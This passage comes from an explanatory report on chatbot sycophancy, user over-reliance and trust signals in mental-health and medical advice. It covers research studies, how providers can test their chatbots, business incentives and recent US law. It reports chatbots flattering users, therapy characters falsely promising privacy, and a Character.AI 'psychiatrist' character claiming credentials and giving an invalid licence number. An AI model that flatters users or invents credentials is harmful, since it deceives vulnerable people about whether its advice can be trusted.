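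The advisory recommends that clinicians ask about chatbot use without judgement, go through any advice the chatbot has given and agree with the patient on limits that fit the treatment plan. If the patient is willing, the clinician can learn more by reading part of a conversation with them than by asking whether it helped, because the clinician can spot risks the chatbot missed or beliefs it failed to challenge. The association wants closer checks on patients who are isolated or have a history of self-harm, psychosis, obsessive-compulsive disorder or substance misuse.

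### When to move to a person

Some situations call for a person immediately, however well the conversation seems to be going:

- thoughts of suicide or self-harm, or of hurting someone else
- violence or threats at home
- hearing or seeing things that others don't, or a growing conviction of being watched, persecuted or chosen for a mission
- several days of very little sleep with unusual energy or recklessness

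In the United States, people can call or text 988, and in the UK and Ireland they can call Samaritans on 116 123. Anyone in immediate danger should call the emergency services.

Other signs call for an appointment or a talk with someone trusted within days:

- The user hides the conversations, or prefers them to the people she used to confide in.
- They take up so much time that sleep, work or study suffers.
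- The chatbot is the only one who agrees with an important belief or decision.
- It encourages her to keep something from her doctor or family.
- She is thinking of changing or stopping a prescribed medicine.
- She feels no better after about a month, or feels worse.

Someone who finds it hard to start a conversation with another person can ask the chatbot to help write the first two sentences, then send them to that person.

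## What designers and providers must do for signals to be worth reading

Most of the precautions so far are for the user to take, but a user sees one conversation at a time and rarely learns which answers were wrong. A chatbot's provider can collect thousands of answers, pay experts to mark them and change the product. The provider should aim to make signals appear more often with right answers than with wrong ones, and to have users rely more on an answer when such a signal is present. A product can do one without the other, so the provider should test each separately.

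### Testing the signal and the user

To test a signal, a provider needs a random sample of real user questions with identifying details removed. Experts who can't see the signal mark each answer right or wrong. For each answer, the provider also records whether it carried the signal, the kind of question and the model version. It can then calculate the likelihood ratio separately for each kind of question.

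Showing that a signal works takes more work when the chatbot is more accurate, because most of the effort goes into finding enough wrong answers. Suppose a signal accompanies 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, so its ratio is 2. If experts mark 1,000 answers and 200 are wrong, the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 1.7 to 2.4. If the chatbot is 98% accurate, only 20 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, and the interval widens to between 1.2 and 3.4. Finding 200 wrong answers would then mean marking 10,000, which would take a doctor more than 800 hours at five minutes each.

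To test how users respond to the signal, the provider needs an experiment in which some people see it and others get the same answers without it. The provider also has to record each person's decision before and after the advice, as Schemmer and colleagues did. The table gives an invented example with 1,000 answers, 800 of them right. Users follow 85% of the answers when none has a warning and 75% when every answer has one. With selective warnings, they follow 60% of the answers that have a warning and 90% of those that don't.

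| What users see | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers followed | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 120 | 170 | 290 |
| The same warning on every answer | 200 | 150 | 350 |
| A warning on 20% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones | 128 | 144 | 272 |

The blanket warning leads to more mistakes than no warning, because it makes users reject right answers as well as wrong ones. A provider that counted only the wrong answers people followed would miss this and call both warnings a success.

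*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three interventions with 400 people, who answered law-school logic questions or estimated numbers from images, then saw a language model's advice and answered again. The interventions were a disclaimer about relying on the model, highlighting that marked uncertainty, and advice that left the answer implicit. They reduced over-reliance but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. In some contexts, people became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the advice.

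### Changing what the chatbot writes

**Training against sycophancy** can make a chatbot's agreement more informative. Google researchers reduced sycophancy in PaLM by training it on artificial examples in which a claim's truth did not depend on the user's opinion. A provider can check such training by running the user's tests for sycophancy on a large scale. It must also check that the answer changes when the user adds a relevant fact, because a model that never changed its answers would pass the first test.

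Steering a model away from agreement can make it overcorrect. In *SWAY* and *FIGS*, some models steered this way tended to disagree with the user or withheld deserved validation. Providers therefore need test cases in which the user is right, and others in which a distressed user needs acknowledgement.

**Calibrated confidence** is partly an engineering problem, and researchers have made some progress on it, but getting users to act on it is harder. In Buçinca and colleagues' *To Trust or to Think* (2021), people who saw a confidence percentage whenever a simulated AI was unsure did not perform significantly differently from people who saw only the AI's suggestion and an explanation. A low percentage may also discourage users from accepting a right answer, and it does little for someone who has nowhere else to ask. Suggesting a next step, such as a question for a pharmacist, would help that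 person more.

**Links** are informative if the linked passage supports the specific claim. Reviewers can mark each link as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant, and the provider can then compare the counts for right and wrong answers. Quoting the passage next to the claim would probably reach more people than a link alone, since two-thirds of Degachi and colleagues' participants opened no links. Checking every passage makes answers slower and more expensive. A provider could find out whether users notice bad links by planting a few in a study whose participants have agreed to be tested.

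**Questions before advice** matter most when users leave out facts, as participants in Bean and colleagues' study did with their symptoms. A provider can remove the decisive fact from a set of test cases and count how often the chatbot asks for it. The provider can then vary the user's answer and check whether the advice changes.

Every clarifying question a chatbot asks gives the user another chance to give up. Suppose a chatbot gets 50% of complicated questions right if it answers at once and 80% if it asks a clarifying question first. If a quarter of users leave before replying, 60% of all users get a right answer. If more than 37.5% leave, fewer users get a right answer than if the chatbot had never asked, although those who left didn't get a wrong one.

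### Making users think first

A provider can also change the order in which people see information. Buçinca and colleagues tested this before ChatGPT existed. They showed 199 people in the United States pictures of meals and asked which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates, and what to replace it with. A simulated AI advised them and was right 75% of the time.

Some participants saw the AI's suggestion at once. Others had to decide for themselves first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. Researchers call such steps *cognitive forcing functions*. These are the results for picking the ingredient to replace:

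| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forced to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps reduced over-reliance by a quarter, but when the AI's suggestion was wrong, people who had to think first still did much worse than people without any AI. Overall, they did no better than people who saw the suggestion at once. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the averages imply that when it was right, those who had to think first chose correctly about 67% of the time, compared with about 72% for those who saw the suggestion at once. This greater under-reliance seems to have cancelled most of the gain from reducing over-reliance.

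The benefit also went mainly to people who enjoy mental effort. When the AI was wrong, this group's share of fully correct decisions rose from 2% to 11%. Among everyone else it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. People who are ill or frightened may not want to make that effort, so these steps could do least for the users who most need protection. Participants also rated the forcing designs as more complex.

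Later work with generative AI has not settled the matter. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed a model's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group got a prompt about the plan's hidden assumptions, another got a prompt about what would change if a key step were different, a third got both, and a fourth got neither.

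People prompted to consider assumptions over-relied least, and those prompted to consider "what if" over-relied most. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the group without prompts. In an analysis that adjusted for the tasks and for differences between participants, however, people with the assumptions prompt had less than half the odds of giving accurate feedback that people without a prompt had. Participants rated the two prompts together as more helpful than either alone, although the combination did not significantly reduce over-reliance.

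The evidence is too inconsistent to justify a prompt on every answer. Asking users to write down their own answer first is still worth trying for high-stakes decisions, partly because it gives the provider a record of users' answers before and after they see the chatbot's, which the test of reliance requires. This step should never delay advice to call an ambulance.

### Learning what happened afterwards

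Feedback on outcomes helped Jones and colleagues' participants to stop following a bad adviser, but chatbots rarely provide it. A provider could ask a random sample of users a month later what the doctor found or whether the refund arrived. A thumbs-up at the end of the chat doesn't count as feedback on outcomes, since it records how the user felt about the answer. Follow-up does require users to reveal more about themselves. Those who came to most harm may also be the least likely to reply, so the provider has to count the people who didn't answer.

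Utah has made an AI system's freedom to act depend on feedback from professionals. Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a pilot in which the company Nolla Health uses AI to prescribe acne treatments from photographs. Physicians review every prescription at first and at least 10% by the final phase. The company may advance to the next phase only if the AI agrees with the physicians 95% of the time and misses no "hard stops", which are presumably reasons never to prescribe.

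This is closer to a proper test than most chatbots get, but the 95% target may prove little. If 97% of applicants were suitable, a system that approved everyone would meet it. Such a system would have to be caught by the rule about hard stops, which requires enough hard-stop cases. By the rule of three, a system that handled 30 of these cases without error could still miss one in ten over the long run.

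Trials with real users are the best check on the whole product, because tests without them have failed to predict how well users do. But trials are slow, and the models in Bean and colleagues' trial were already old when the results appeared. A provider can get results faster by releasing an update to a random group of users first and comparing their decisions with everyone else's. Even a large trial can miss a rare danger, so someone still has to look for harmful replies directly, as staff did in the Therabot trial.

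### Why agreement pays

A provider that made all these changes might lose customers. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people were 13% more willing to return to the chatbot that agreed with them. Suppose a candid version gets 20% of answers wrong and 50% of its users return the next week, while an agreeable version gets 24% wrong but 13% more of its users return, or 56.5%.

The agreeable version gives 40,000 more wrong answers and keeps 65,000 more users. Even if every extra wrong answer drove a user away, the company would still be 25,000 users ahead. These figures are invented, apart from the 13%, and people don't always do what they say they are willing to do. But a company that chose between versions by counting returning users would pick the agreeable one, even if nobody intended to mislead users.

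Accuracy alone may not win users back. In Buçinca and colleagues' study, participants who trusted and liked the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong.

Character.AI, a site where people create and talk to invented characters, holds its users' attention for much longer than a question-and-answer tool would need to. Its roughly 12 million monthly users spend an average of 120 minutes a day there, according to a court filing by a group of US states, described in Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026). Long use isn't proof of harm, or even of sycophancy. It also didn't make the company profitable. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month when it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

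The proposed sale, which still needed a judge's approval in early December, would pass adult users' chat histories to the buyer. The states say some of those users had disclosed self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or had used the characters much like therapists. They also say the contract doesn't require the buyer to follow existing privacy policies. Character.AI replies that the transfer lets people keep their characters and histories, and that it excludes under-18s' accounts. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the new owner is committed to upholding its safety standards.

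A chatbot can also promise confidentiality whether or not its provider keeps conversations private. In *Character.AI and Meta "therapy" chatbots spark FTC complaint*, Thubron describes a 2025 complaint by US consumer groups. Therapy characters on both companies' platforms assured users that their conversations were private, while the companies' own terms allowed them to use the conversations for training and advertising.

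In January 2026, families settled five US cases over suicides and severe mental health crises among minors who had used chatbots, according to Holland & Knight. In their filings, the families objected partly to design features that allegedly fostered emotional dependency. The settlements don't establish that the allegations were true, but they give companies a financial reason to reconsider those features.

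### What companies say they measure

OpenAI and Anthropic publish some measurements of how their chatbots treat users. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. Anthropic publishes sycophancy results for new models, using tests in which one model plays the user and another grades the conversation. It has also released a tool that lets outsiders run such tests.

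Such scores can show whether one version is better than the last by the company's own standard. Users can't learn from them how often a reassuring answer turns out to be wrong, because that requires graded answers to real questions.

Outside checks cover only part of the problem. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran safety tests on each other's models, and Anthropic found some sycophancy in nearly all the models it examined from both companies. A competitor is more independent than the developer but still has an interest in the result. Academic teams have tested sycophancy in *FIGS* and stated confidence in *ConfidenceBench* with only ordinary access to the models, which doesn't show them what users did after reading an answer. Only the provider can link answers to users' later actions at scale, so it would have to share that data before anyone else could verify that its signals work in practice.

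### A chatbot that claimed a medical licence

A claim to hold a professional licence is a strong trust signal, because a real licence is hard to get and easy to lose. Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), filed in court on 1 May on behalf of the state's medical board, describes a Character.AI chatbot making such a claim to a state investigator who had opened a free account.

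He searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Users had already interacted with it about 45,500 times. When he wrote that he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated, the chatbot mentioned depression and asked if he wanted to book an assessment. He asked whether it could assess if medication might help. It replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor."

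The chatbot also claimed to have studied at Imperial College London, practised for seven years and registered as a psychiatrist in Britain. When the investigator asked about Pennsylvania, the chatbot said it was licensed there too and gave a licence number that, according to the petition, is not valid.

A language model can easily write a licence number when a careful user asks for credentials. The number seems checkable, but it becomes evidence only when someone looks it up in the state's register and finds that it belongs to the person they think they are talking to.

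Other chatbots have behaved as Emilie did. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reports that chatbots on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI all gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers when a journalist prompted them. The journalist sometimes had to create the doctor by writing its description, so users of those sites might not come across one by accident. On Character.AI, by contrast, a character named as a licensed therapist had exchanged 46 million messages by the time of the 2025 complaint. The complaint accused both platforms of breaking their own rules against such characters.

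Character.AI told Bloomberg Law (*Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice*) that users create the characters for entertainment and that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer. According to the law firm Dechert's summary, the company also argues that a user who has been told a character is fictional can't reasonably claim to have relied on it.

That argument may not help much against this claim. Pennsylvania is using its Medical Practice Act, which forbids practising medicine, or offering to, without a licence, and the petition quotes a provision that the state need not show that anyone was injured. It is harder to say whether the Act covers a company whose software plays a doctor. According to Mondaq's *Character Flaw*, the case doesn't depend on any law written for AI, so a ruling for the state could affect chatbots in places without one.

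Governor Shapiro's administration wants an injunction to stop the site's chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. *AI Chatbot's Medical Claims Highlight Enforcement Risks* (Nath, Quinn and Humphries, 2026) reports that the case was still before the court on 18 August. Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against a company, but US law makes an exception for governments enforcing their regulations, so the October bankruptcy filing doesn't by itself end the case.

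### The law in December 2026

Newer laws deal with chatbots directly. Most require a chatbot to disclose that it is a machine, forbid it from posing as a professional, or restrict its use for therapy.

| Law | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| California AB 489 | AI products may not imply that a licensed health professional is giving the advice | In force since 1 January 2026 |
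| California SB 243 | Companion chatbots must disclose that they are AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a protocol for suicidal users | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| California AB 1979 | AI may not perform licensed clinical functions on its own | Signed, and under the state's usual timetable due to start on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois HB 1806 | AI may not conduct therapy or make therapeutic decisions on its own | In force since August 2025 |
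| China's rules on human-like interactive services | A draft from December 2025 required reminders that the user is talking to AI, and a prompt to pause after two hours | In force since 15 July 2026 |

Illinois lets licensed therapists use AI for administrative work, and its law doesn't cover self-help material that isn't presented as therapy. Nevada also restricted AI therapy in 2025. Holland & Knight reports that Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont banned AI therapy chatbots in 2026.

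Users lose almost nothing from bans on false credentials, because such credentials mislead people and have no honest use. Limits on AI therapy are harder to judge. They protect people from a product that might miss a suicide risk, but they may take away a purpose-built app from someone who can't get an appointment. If that person turns to a general chatbot that never calls itself a therapist, she may have less supervision than before. Kuta and colleagues' small pilot found no clear difference in benefit between the two kinds of chatbot, but it could provide little evidence about rare harms.

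None of the provisions in the table requires a chatbot's confidence to match its accuracy. A company can disclose that its chatbot is a machine, avoid every medical title and still let it tell a man with cancer that cancer is highly unlikely. Consumer law may cover some of this. Mondaq reports that Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, alleging that the company had promoted ChatGPT in a way that made people think it could diagnose medical conditions. The claim is about advertising, and no court has yet decided whether it is true.

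A New York bill comes closer to changing the provider's incentives. Under S7263A, an operator could not escape liability by telling users that they are talking to a chatbot, and the state's attorney general could seek up to $15,000 a day for violations. Dechert reports that the state Senate passed the bill on 26 May 2026 and sent it to the Assembly. The amended version no longer lets individuals sue, so harmed users would depend on the attorney general to act.

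### Whether it helps to know that it is a machine

There is only weak evidence that people become more careful once they know they are talking to AI, as disclosure laws assume. In Jones and colleagues' last experiment, nearly everyone who talked to GPT-5 recognised it as an AI, yet it persuaded people more often than the human advisers did. As in the study of AI moral advisers, knowing that an adviser is a machine may lower trust without lowering reliance. It could even raise reliance for tasks where people think machines are more confident than humans, as they did in most of Colombatto and Fleming's experiments.

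Jones and colleagues did not test disclosure itself. In a direct test, researchers would tell a random half of users that they are talking to a machine, leave the other half to guess, and compare how often each group follows right and wrong answers. The test would need a setting where users could realistically be unsure, because most people who open ChatGPT know it is a machine.

Disclosure is still useful when it corrects a false belief. Someone who thinks Emilie is a psychiatrist may also believe that Emilie could lose a licence, has examined other patients and will remember to follow up. They may tell the chatbot things they would not tell a company. But a notice at the top of every chat doesn't show which answers are right, and a character that claims to be licensed when asked undermines it. A provider that wants the disclosure to work should make the chatbot answer that question by saying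 that it is a program, has no licence and cannot carry out an assessment.
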